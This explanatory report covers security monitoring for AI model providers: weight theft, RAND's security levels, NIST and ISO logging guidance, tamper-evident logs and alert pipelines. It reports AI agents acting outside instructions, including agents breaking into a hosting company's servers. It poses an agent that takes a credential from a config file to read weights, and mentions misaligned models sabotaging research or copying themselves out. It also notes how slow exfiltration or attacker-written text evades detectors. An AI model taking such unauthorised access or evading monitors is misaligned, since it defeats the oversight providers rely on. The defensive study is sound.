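# Security event monitoring across the machine learning lifecycle

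## The systems, the attackers and the vocabulary of monitoring

Security event monitoring is the practice of recording what happens in computer systems and examining the records for signs of attack. Banks and telephone companies have done it for decades. Companies that build AI models use largely the same tools, but what they protect is unusual, because a trained model is a set of files that is very expensive to make and can be copied for almost nothing. A model's provider is the company that develops it and then releases it or runs it for others. Providers watch for theft of the model, sabotage during training, and misuse once customers have access.

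### One model, from data to customers

Suppose a provider wants to train a large language model. Its engineers first scrape web pages and buy text from commercial suppliers. They bring this data in through data transfer nodes, the machines that move large volumes of data between outside networks and internal storage. Much of the data is public, so secrecy matters less at this stage than integrity, because an attacker who can alter the training data might be able to alter the model.

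Attackers may also target code, both the provider's own training programs and the open-source libraries they depend on. Attackers can use the libraries to get into the provider's systems. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes how attackers targeted the machine-learning framework PyTorch in December 2022 with a malicious package called torchtriton. A rival would want to read the provider's own code because it contains the techniques that make its training efficient.

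Training runs for weeks or months on thousands of linked accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips). It produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. Because hardware fails often at this scale, the training job regularly saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint. A late checkpoint may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Checkpoints often sit in object storage, which supports little beyond writing and fetching objects. This simplicity helps defenders, because anyone copying the model out of storage has to issue fetch requests, and the storage service can record each one.

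At every step, researchers, administrators and automated jobs hold passwords, keys and tokens that give access to the data, the code or the weights. An attacker who steals one of these credentials gains the access it provides.

When training ends, the provider enters the model in a registry, a catalogue of versions with their storage locations and approval status. A false entry could give customers the wrong model, and Guo and Tomlinson want a human to give final approval before a model goes into production. The provider then loads the weights onto inference servers, the machines that answer requests, behind an AI gateway that receives customer queries and routes them. User traffic, meaning the prompts and answers, is a new asset at this stage and may contain a customer's trade secrets or medical details. The provider may instead publish the weights for anyone to download. The weights are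 then no longer secret, but users still need assurance that the file they download is the one the provider published.

### From telemetry to incident

Telemetry is the stream of records that these machines emit about their activity. An event is any observable occurrence in a computer system, such as a login, a file read or a model request, and nearly all events are harmless.

Suppose a researcher's account fetches the 400 files of a checkpoint at three in the morning, from a laptop that has never accessed that storage before. The storage service records 400 events, one for each read. A rule in the monitoring software compares them with the account's history and raises an alert, a notice that something looks suspicious. The analyst who investigates may find that the researcher was travelling and had a deadline, in which case the alert was false and the reads were ordinary events. If someone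 else was using the researcher's password, the reads were adverse events, meaning events with actual or possible harmful consequences for security. Theft of weights will almost certainly meet the provider's written criteria for a formal response, so the company declares an incident.

An event can be adverse without producing an alert, because alerts depend on the rules someone wrote. If the thief had fetched ten files a night from the researcher's usual machine, there might have been six weeks of adverse events and no alert.

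Logging means keeping records, and monitoring means examining them, by software or by people. Neither stops an attack by itself, so systems also need prevention. If the storage service refuses a request from an unfamiliar laptop, for example, the theft fails even if no analyst is watching. A two-terabyte checkpoint takes about four and a half hours to copy out over a line of one gigabit per second, and under half an hour at ten gigabits, so an analyst who reads the alert the next morning will usually be too late to stop the theft. Investigators will still need the audit log, which records who did what to which resource, when and with what result. The log must be protected, because investigators cannot rely on it if the intruder could have edited it.

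### The attackers and RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual reference on who might steal a model and how. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, which lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. Only five are specific to AI: flaws in machine-learning software, sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain, prompts that cause a system to execute code, and two ways of copying a model through its answers. The other 33 could be used against any company with secrets. They range from unpatched software, stolen passwords and forgotten copies on a less secure machine to bribery, wiretaps and military takeover. Some leave far better traces than others. Logging in with a stolen password creates a record, but a wiretap outside the building or a signal leaking from a cable may leave nothing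 in the provider's telemetry.

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) to match each. A system at SL3, for example, should be likely to withstand OC3 attackers. Each level has a benchmark, a list of minimum measures that includes everything from the levels below. The table shows each attacker definition beside the monitoring that the matching benchmark adds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, reprints the definitions used here.

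| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough upper bound of one operation | Monitoring the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access log or audit trail |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Logging of all sensitive interactions; tracking of weight copies across the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access | Manual review of sensitive interactions; automated anomaly detection; screening of queries; checks against a known-good configuration |
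| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, state resources | Time-buffered review; hardware protection of the logs; anomaly detection across the logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state resources | No new monitoring entry; a completely isolated network for stored weights |

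RAND's security levels introduce most of the monitoring by SL3. From SL4 on, RAND does not trust software alone with anything critical, and by SL5 it relies mainly on isolation.

Criminals appear in the lower three categories and state services in the upper two. The leading states can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year. Insiders are harder to place in these categories. A disgruntled researcher shares OC3 with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the researcher has little money and needs little because they already have access. The SL2 benchmark leaves insiders out of its threat model, but RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

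OC3 also includes competitors that engage in industrial espionage, but the campaigns that US agencies attributed to competitors in September 2026 relied on querying the models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers.

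The remaining attacker is the provider's own software. AI agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools and accounts. They can act outside their instructions, as when OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among the "insiders". The 2024 categories contain no such attacker, and a scale based on budgets and headcounts fits it badly, since an agent has no money but may have extensive access. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts where effort would be worthwhile. Threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security or oversight services.

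RAND's scale also relies heavily on expert judgement. The interviewees agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Known cases cannot resolve this disagreement, because sophisticated intruders tend to stay hidden for years and much of what states do never becomes public.

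### The framework since 2024

In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn that level into requirements. Version 0.1, from March 2026, builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls and concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It describes misaligned models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat". It leaves measures specific to these models for a later revision, though the authors expect the defences against states to provide much of the same protection.

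Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the security levels from weight theft to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind efficient training. They cover 44 attack vectors and use a separate set of levels for insights, so a provider might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Monitoring helps less with insights, because weights fill terabytes while a researcher can pass on an idea in a conversation that no log records. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes standards at SL4 and SL5 strength against tampering, such as planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour) in a model.

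Outsiders cannot easily establish which security level a provider has reached. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below level 3. The claim rests on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. RAND's benchmarks are not a compliance regime, so the meaning of "level 3" depends on the assessor's interpretation. If the report is right, neither company meets the benchmark for withstanding an ordinary operation by a leading state service.

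### What machine learning adds to ordinary monitoring

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run it, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. The size of the files helps the defender, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a design document.

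A training cluster is harder to monitor than an office network. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware there failing daily and sometimes hourly, so a machine that disappears and restarts is routine, though it might deserve an alert elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques that work in enterprise IT may be infeasible at AI throughput, and that lost computing time complicates any decision to halt a suspicious job. Many researchers also have legitimate reasons to handle model weights, so a malicious read looks much like any other. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with access cut to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or impractical.

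Some attacks arrive as valid queries. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour, or parts of its weights, through its query interface, commonly through distillation. Each request can use a valid key, contain a permissible question and receive a normal answer. If anything reveals the campaign, it is the pattern across many requests and accounts, which is why Guo and Tomlinson call logging queries together with their answers a key first step. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated classifiers working alongside investigations into coordinated attempts. A rival can avoid much of this monitoring by buying conversations from third parties, since the provider has no logs of those sales. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive.

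Monitoring rules commonly compare an account's activity with its own past. This works tolerably well for a person with habits or a program with one fixed job. But an agent with legitimate credentials may write new code and use its tools differently on every task, so unusual activity on its account is less informative.

### Who can see what

Many providers rent machines from a cloud host, so the records of one attack may be held by different companies. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to keep its weights safe, and the data centre operator has to protect itself from both.

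A provider sees what its own software logs, which covers logins, checkpoint reads and the behaviour of training jobs. It also sees prompts and answers if it runs the gateway and chooses to keep them. On a rented machine, it generally cannot see much below the operating system.

The host can monitor the hardware through each server's baseboard management controller, a small processor that works independently of the operating system, reports temperature and power draw, and can change firmware settings. The host also knows which tenants share hardware, so it is best placed to notice a tenant breaking out of a virtual machine to reach a neighbour's data. Confidential computing processes the provider's data inside a protected hardware enclave that is meant to shut out even the data centre's operators, so it also prevents them from inspecting that data on the provider's behalf. How much of its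 own telemetry the host shares depends on the contract.

Customers can see which employee or program used an API key, which documents went into a prompt, and what the model's answer triggered in their own systems. When a key leaks, the provider may notice only a rise in valid traffic, but the customer can tell that none of its staff sent it.

All of this depends on how a model reaches its users. If a cloud host sells access through its own service, the host may hold the request log, and the provider may depend on the host for reports of abuse. If a customer runs the weights on its own premises, the provider has whatever logs the contract grants. If the weights are published, the provider usually has no request log to examine. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes, by contrast, a case in which Anthropic found users working with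 Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts. Anthropic could do this in part because the model ran on a closed system that the company oversaw.

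## What an event record contains and how events are classified

A provider, its cloud host and its customers can combine their records only if they agree on what an event is and write down comparable details. Most of the shared vocabulary comes from NIST.

### From event to incident

NIST's incident-response guide, SP 800-61 Rev. 3 (2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies. The guide uses the US federal law definition of an incident, which is an occurrence that either actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or violates or is about to violate a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. The second condition matters a good deal for AI because a paying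 customer can misuse a model without endangering any of the provider's systems.

Under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024), a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes, monitoring finds "potentially adverse events", analysts examine them, and the organisation declares an incident when adverse events meet criteria it has defined in advance. Laws on reporting set their own criteria, but otherwise the organisation chooses them. Two providers with identical logs can therefore report different numbers of incidents without either being wrong.

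Suppose a service account, which is used by a program rather than a person, reads all 400 parts of an unreleased checkpoint at 03:00 from a machine in the training cluster that has no scheduled job. The account has permission to read checkpoints, so every request succeeds. The reads become potentially adverse once someone notices that no job explains them. Proving that the weights reached an outsider may take weeks, so a cautious provider would write its criteria to cover any unexplained read of a complete unreleased checkpoint and declare an incident without waiting for proof.

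### The fields of a usable record

SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, has three controls on creating event records. AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log and explain why they are enough for a later investigation. AU-3 lists what each record must establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people, programs or objects involved. AU-12 requires systems to have the ability to produce these records and to use it.

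A provider can comply fully with AU-3 and still miss the 03:00 reads if it decided under AU-2 that reads were too numerous to log. This failure is realistic because large cloud services often leave logging of individual storage reads off by default, and customers who turn it on pay for the volume.

Records from AI systems need further fields. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., December 2025) proposes logging detection thresholds and the settings used at inference, when a model answers requests. It also proposes that organisations keep the dataset version, the training date and the hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). Records from a training cluster also need a job identifier. The table shows these fields for the first of the 400 reads, with invented values.

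| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Object read | Storage service |
| Time | 03:00:07, with time zone | Storage service |
| Place | Checkpoint store of the training cluster | Storage service |
| Source | Internal address of node 417 | Storage service |
| Outcome | Success, 5 GB sent | Storage service |
| Identity | Service account of the evaluation pipeline | Storage service |
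| Object | Part 1 of 400 | Storage service |
| Model version | Unreleased model, training step 180,000 | Model registry |
| Job identifier | None | Job scheduler |
| Dataset hash | Fingerprint of the training data | Model registry |
| Detection threshold | Alert after 50 parts read outside a job in one hour | Monitoring software |
| Inference settings | Not applicable | (No model ran) |
| Human or AI agent | Unknown | Identity system, if it keeps this |

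A complete event record has to be assembled from several systems. The storage service logs the account, the address and the object, but not the job. Monitoring software has to look up node 417 in the scheduler's records for that minute to identify the job, and look up the file path in the registry to identify the model. Providers can avoid the first lookup by issuing each job its own short-lived credential, which puts the job number into every request.

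"None", "not applicable" and "unknown" are different values. If a logging format leaves all three blank, a blank could mean that the lookup failed or that the scheduler was working properly and had no job on that node, which is the most suspicious fact in the case.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If the provider later discovers that someone tampered with a dataset, staff can use the dataset hash to find every checkpoint trained on that version. The hash does little to explain a theft. Copying it into millions of read records would be wasteful, and a reference to the checkpoint's registry entry serves the same purpose.

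Detection thresholds help investigators interpret the absence of an alert. If the limit that night had been 500 parts, reading 400 would not have triggered an alert, whether or not the reads were legitimate. When the event is a request to a model, investigators may need the inference settings to reproduce a harmful answer. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the versions of the standing instructions and safety filters.

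The last field is the hardest to fill. The account name shows whose permissions the program used, but not who or what started it. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents "unique, non-shared identities". If five pipelines share one account, the 03:00 record could have come from any of the five, started by anyone able to run it. For an AI agent, the record should name the person who assigned the task, the agent itself, and the account whose permissions it used.

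### NIST's draft profile for AI

The Cyber AI Profile adds advice on AI to each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework. Megas and colleagues sort the advice into three areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). Every outcome has a proposed priority in each area, from 1 (highest) to 3. Each outcome's code gives its function and category in the Framework, so PR.PS-04 is the fourth outcome under Protect, Platform Security.

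| Outcome | Secure / Defend / Thwart | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| PR.PS-04: generate logs for continuous monitoring | 1 / 1 / 1 | Log AI-specific metrics and parameters. Where AI helps with defence, log requests, responses and whether the responses matched policy |
| DE.CM-01: monitor networks | 2 / 1 / 1 | Track AI traffic separately from other traffic, so that analysts can tell whether a human or an AI initiated an adverse event |
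| DE.CM-09: monitor hardware, software, runtime environments and data | 1 / 1 / 2 | Track what AI systems do, including code they write and run; look for unexpected file writes, calls to other software or new executable files |
| DE.AE-08: declare incidents when adverse events meet the criteria | 3 / 3 / 2 | Standard practice for AI systems; explainable criteria for declaring an AI-enabled attack |
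| RS.MA-03: categorise and prioritise incidents | 2 / 1 / 1 | Create new incident categories for AI attack methods |

Of these five outcomes, only logging has the top priority throughout. The low rating for DE.AE-08 is hard to reconcile with RS.MA-03. If AI needs new categories of incident, a provider will presumably also have to revise its criteria for declaring one, yet the draft treats declaring incidents as ordinary practice.

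Megas and colleagues are also optimistic about network traffic, expecting separate tracking to make it "easy" to see whether a human or an AI initiated an event. That may be true in an office where a few chatbots share the network with hundreds of employees. But in a training cluster, nearly all traffic belongs to an AI system, so the 03:00 reads would be classified as AI no matter who caused them. An agent working on a researcher's machine with the researcher's credentials can also produce much the same traffic as the researcher.

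All of this is provisional because the document is an initial preliminary draft. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026. At a workshop that month, participants raised the Profile's stability over time and the need for a consistent AI taxonomy, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. NIST held further working sessions in April and May. Its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

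"SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to use in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents they have already issued keep their wording. NIST therefore renamed a related project, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), to COSIS on 20 October. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes the project's scope. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system, and NIST proposes five use cases, from chat assistants to groups of agents.

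The overlays are further from completion than the Profile. NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the first overlay by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. In late October, the January outline was still the newest document listed on the project page. It covers predictive AI, with forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants as examples. Its proposed controls include AU-2 and AU-6 (the control on reviewing audit records), but neither has yet been adapted to AI.

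The overlay for AI developers is the most relevant to model providers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 to NIST's existing guidance on secure AI development and managing misuse, with the note "resources pending". Until NIST publishes it, a provider that wants NIST controls for a training cluster has to pick them from the general catalogue.

### Ways of classifying an event

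Once an event is recorded, someone has to decide which team should see it and how urgently. Classifying events by lifecycle stage helps because the stage indicates what is normal. Jobs routinely read whole checkpoints when training restarts after a hardware failure, but a similar read long after training has finished calls for an explanation. The stages vary between standards. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 uses five: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026). NIST's outline uses training, deployment and maintenance, plus a "continuous" label for controls that always apply. An unreleased checkpoint belongs to development in the ETSI scheme and training in the NIST one. If it is the final checkpoint and is waiting for approval, neither scheme has an obvious place for it.

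Stage labels can also reflect assumptions about risk. NIST's outline applies the control for preventing exfiltration to deployment and maintenance, on the assumption that exfiltration during training may do less harm and may be preventable with ordinary IT methods. That is reasonable for a company that screens job applications, but it would be a poor assumption for a frontier provider, whose late training checkpoints are already valuable.

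Events can be classified by the assets they involve. The 03:00 reads involve the weights and the service account's credential, which different teams probably manage. The storage team can block access to the checkpoint, but if somebody stole the credential, the identity team has to revoke it before the thief uses it elsewhere.

The traditional scheme classifies events by the property they harm. Theft harms confidentiality, tampering harms integrity, and flooding a service with requests harms availability. Reading a checkpoint leaves it unchanged, so the example concerns only confidentiality. Megas and colleagues advise treating a model as generally at least as sensitive as its training data, since an attacker may be able to recover some of that data from it. A stolen checkpoint could therefore expose personal information as well as trade secrets.

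MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, classifies by technique and groups techniques by the attacker's aims. If a thief was responsible for the 03:00 reads, three entries could apply: the use of valid accounts, the collection of AI artefacts, and exfiltration by ordinary cyber means. The reads alone support at most the first two. An analyst needs egress records, which cover traffic leaving the protected environment, to establish exfiltration. Once an analyst has identified one step of an attack, ATLAS helps them work out where to look for the steps before and after it.

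ATLAS has a separate entry for extracting a model through its query interface. Two thefts that each give a rival a usable model can therefore fall under different techniques, and they will usually leave traces in different logs. ATLAS describes attacks, so it has no suitable entry for an engineer who carelessly ran a program outside the scheduler.

ATLAS also lists defences, including AI telemetry logging. Megas and colleagues cite this defence for several of their monitoring outcomes, but not for PR.PS-04, the logging outcome. The omission looks like an oversight in an early draft.

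Severity depends on whether the label describes a single record or the whole case. A storage service would log each of the 400 reads at the lowest level, but together they could indicate the most serious theft a provider can suffer. Severity labels also tend to mix the size of the possible harm with the probability that it is real. At 03:01 the possible harm is enormous and the probability is unclear. If an analyst averages the two into "medium", the next person cannot tell this case from a near-certain theft of something minor. Providers do better to record the two separately and treat the first severity label as provisional. The Framework has a separate outcome for estimating and validating an incident's magnitude during the response.

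### Security event, misuse or safety failure

If the provider investigates the 03:00 reads and finds that an intruder stole the service account's key, everyone will call it a security incident. If it finds instead that an engineer restarted an evaluation by hand and bypassed the scheduler, it was probably a breach of procedure, and perhaps the engineer only needs to be taught the correct procedure.

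Now suppose a researcher asked an AI agent to compare several checkpoints, and the agent found the credential in a configuration file and read the weights directly because the job queue was full. The security team will see an insider using access it was never meant to have, while the safety team will see a model acting outside its instructions. Both descriptions are correct, and the storage records look the same as they would if a thief had read the weights. NIST's phrase "without lawful authority" is hard to apply because the account had permission and the agent's authority came from a vague request. The part of the definition about violating policy fits better, as long as the provider has a policy on what its agents may do.

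Staff may also disagree about how to classify misuse by customers. If a customer with a valid key gets a model to write malware, the provider's data and services may be unharmed. Staff who judge events by confidentiality, integrity and availability may see nothing to report, while staff who enforce the usage policy see a serious violation. The classification also depends on how the customer got the malware. A customer who used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards, attacked a security control. If the customer just asked and the model complied, the safeguards failed without an attack, and the event is both misuse and a safety failure.

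Some safety failures involve neither an attacker nor a rule-breaker. For example, a model might give a dangerous medical instruction in response to an innocent question. This fits NIST's broad definition of an adverse event, which applies regardless of cause, but NIST's incident guide covers cybersecurity, so the case would normally go to another team. Distillation is also hard to classify. Every query may be permissible, so the abuse team may treat the campaign as a breach of the terms of service, even though the result resembles the theft that the security team is trying to prevent.

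These disagreements cause harm when the provider's software allows only one label per case. The first team to open the case chooses its label, and the other teams may never see it. The annual count of security incidents then depends partly on who was on duty. A better design keeps the original observation separate from its interpretation, allows several labels, and records who added each one and when, so that revising a label does not erase the earlier judgement.

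Megas and colleagues advise categorising AI-related reports differently from others. But a simple "AI-related" flag would be hard to apply, because most of the attacks on weights that RAND lists are not specific to AI. Analysts could disagree about whether a stolen password to a checkpoint store belongs in the AI category, but they would probably agree that the incident involves weights, a credential and a loss of confidentiality.

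### Formats for exchanging records

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products common names for their fields. Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched it in 2022, and version 1.0 followed in 2023. Every event has a class, an activity, a time and a severity. For example, a read through a cloud storage interface can be classified as API Activity, class 6003, with activity 2 for "read". The schema multiplies the class number by 100 and adds the activity number, so the full type is 600302. Analysts can search for that number across products from different companies.

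OCSF can record the account, address and outcome of the 03:00 reads, but its releases up to 2025 had no event class for training jobs or checkpoints. A provider can add its own extension or put the job identifier in an area for unmapped data, but another company's software will not be able to interpret either.

OpenTelemetry comes from software engineering, where developers use it to find slow or faulty components. Its conventions for generative AI name the fields of a model request: the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the number of tokens, and any agent or tool involved. Recording prompts and answers is optional, partly because they are sensitive. During 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, and it renamed some fields between releases, which can break a detection rule that searches for the old name. The conventions also don't help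 with the 03:00 reads, which involved no request to the model.

ISO/IEC 24970 is a standard on what AI systems should log rather than a data format. The draft text in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a log entry that may contain a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. It groups the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Organisations must explain how they decide which events are relevant and which of those to log, and must specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. The list of defined terms includes "log" and "log entry" but not "event". An annex offers an information model only as an example, so two organisations could follow the standard and still produce incompatible logs.

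The draft focuses on the running AI system: what users send it, what its components exchange and what data it uses. Attacks are among the triggers, but the scheme only loosely fits an event in which an account copies weights from storage without running the model.

Voting on that draft ended in February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June, but stressed that it was not yet final. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and lists the European version as a final draft. A companion standard for the EU AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is less advanced. It went out for comment on 28 May and is not yet harmonised, so following it does not yet create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the German technology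 association VDE, the standard's logging requirements include logging for monitoring after a product's release and risk management to identify the right events.

Providers can use OCSF to describe the infrastructure and OpenTelemetry to describe requests to models, with a shared request number linking the two. ISO/IEC 24970 helps to document the choices. The fields that made the 03:00 reads suspicious remain the least standardised, so a provider and its cloud host will have to agree on how to record a job identifier or a checkpoint's place in a training run.

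### Protecting the log

An intruder who controls the checkpoint store may try to delete the 400 records. The usual defence is to send each record within seconds to a separate system with append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. This protects records that have already arrived, but an intruder can still stop new ones by switching off logging at the source. The monitoring system should therefore treat a change in logging settings, or an unexpected gap in records, as an event.

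Hash chaining makes changes to event records detectable. The system computes a fingerprint of the first record, h₁ = H(r₁), where H is the hash function. Each later fingerprint covers its own record and the previous fingerprint, so h₂ = H(h₁, r₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, r₃). If an intruder edits record 120, the recomputed fingerprints will no longer match the stored ones from 120 onward.

An intruder who controls the entire log could recalculate the chain from record 120 onwards so that it looks intact. The provider therefore has to copy the latest fingerprint at regular intervals to a place the intruder cannot reach. If it does so every minute, the intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of records unnoticed. Chaining also does not detect records that were false when the system wrote them, or events that no machine logged.

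Checking a long chain means recalculating all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one fingerprint covers everything. To show that a record is among a million, an auditor needs only about 20 hashes. The VeritasChain Standards Organization proposes a format for AI logs that combines hash chains, digital signatures and Merkle trees with public append-only logs. Amazon's CloudTrail has offered signed and linked fingerprints of its log files for years, so the organization is too sweeping when it claims in a press release that current logging practices offer no cryptographic protection against tampering.

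Synchronised clocks matter because the case against the service account depends on comparing timestamps from two machines. Suppose the scheduler's records show that an evaluation job on node 417 ended at 02:58. If the scheduler's clock is three minutes slow, the job ended at 03:01, and reads that began at 03:00 may have been part of it. Time zones can also mislead analysts, since 03:00 UTC is 8 p.m. in California in summer, when many researchers are still working. The ISO/IEC draft recommends standard timestamps from which the time zone can be determined, and it requires organisations to justify the accuracy of the timestamps they use.

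The people who administer the checkpoint store should not also administer its logs. Otherwise, one bribed employee or stolen administrator password is enough to take the weights and remove the evidence. SP 800-53 covers this under AU-9, which includes options to restrict log management to a small group of privileged users and to keep the records on a physically separate system. At security level 4, RAND adds hardware protection for the logs, because an intruder who could defeat the software could also defeat any permissions it enforces.

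Retention periods limit how far back an investigator can look. A thief who copies ten parts of a 400-part checkpoint each night needs 40 nights to take all of it. If the provider keeps its records for 30 days and discovers the theft on the last night, the log will cover only 300 parts, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the thief has only three quarters of the model. Keeping these records longer takes little storage. At one kilobyte each, records of a million reads a day take up about 365 gigabytes a year, less than a fifth of the size of one two-terabyte checkpoint. Stored prompts and answers take up far more room and raise privacy problems, so providers have reason to set a separate and often shorter limit for them.

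## How records become alerts, and how often alerts are wrong

Large providers produce far more records than people can read, so software has to discard nearly all of them and pass the rest to analysts. The discarded records may include traces of an attack.

### The detection pipeline

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested such a pipeline on a simulated 200-person technology company, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. In one test, the company's systems recorded 422,509 events a day. Detectors reduced these to 4,732 signals, each marking something that one detector found suspicious, and other software merged the signals into 85 alerts.

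Machines, storage services, job schedulers and gateways first send copies of their records to a central search system, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management). Desseaux's *AI Security Monitoring* describes a version for machine-learning systems built entirely from open-source software. The volume of a type of record is a poor guide to its value for detecting attacks. When Canale removed the records of what programs did while running, the share of attacks detected fell from 72% to 28%. Removing the performance-monitoring records, which made up 14% of the total, made no measurable difference.

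Normalisation converts the records to common field names and identifies which entries refer to the same person or machine. Without an inventory linking people to their laptops, Canale's software treated each person and their laptop as unrelated and raised 64% more false alerts.

Correlation joins records from different sources. For example, software might compare the 03:00 checkpoint reads with the scheduler's records and find no job that accounts for them. The reads would look more suspicious if network records showed a large upload soon afterwards.

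Scoring gives each alert a number so that analysts can start with the worst. The number is usually good only for ranking. Analysts can't read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of an attack unless somebody has checked the scores against known outcomes.

During triage, an analyst examines the context and either closes the alert or escalates it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a colleague will review a wrongly escalated alert, but a wrongly closed one may get no further review. If the alert is real, responders revoke the credential, block the connection or isolate the machine, and the provider decides whether to declare an incident.

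### Four kinds of detector

A fixed rule matches a pattern written in advance, such as more than 50 checkpoint parts read outside a job within an hour. Rules are fast, and an analyst can see why one fired. But they miss activity that nobody foresaw when writing them. For example, a thief who takes ten parts a night stays under this limit. Rules also fire on harmless activity that fits the pattern. Security teams respond by adding exceptions, which also apply to an intruder who takes over an exempted account.

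A baseline detector learns what is normal for each account, machine or job and flags departures from it. A common measure for volumes is the z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the current count, μ the past average and σ the standard deviation. If the evaluation pipeline reads 20 parts on an average night, with a standard deviation of 10, then reading 400 parts gives z = 38, far above any sensible threshold. A baseline detector can catch a method nobody has seen before, but it does badly with an account that normally reads whole checkpoints, and an intruder can increase the volume slowly until the larger number looks normal.

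Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless activity. This suits malware, because researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of samples. Even with that much data, a classifier may rely on features unrelated to harm. Canale trained one on the raw bytes of programs, and it wrongly flagged only 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar development tools, but 29.9% of those built with tools missing from its training data. Providers have no comparable collection of weight thefts, so they would have to train mostly on simulated ones.

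A language model can review alerts at the end of the pipeline. It receives the alert, the events behind it and some context, and returns a verdict with reasons. It can use information that is hard to put into a rule, such as a ticket explaining why an engineer ran a job by hand. It is too slow to review every event, since Canale's models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert while a simple rule needs about a millionth of a second per event. It also cannot catch an attack that no earlier stage flagged, and attackers can write some of the text it reads.

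### Why most alerts are false

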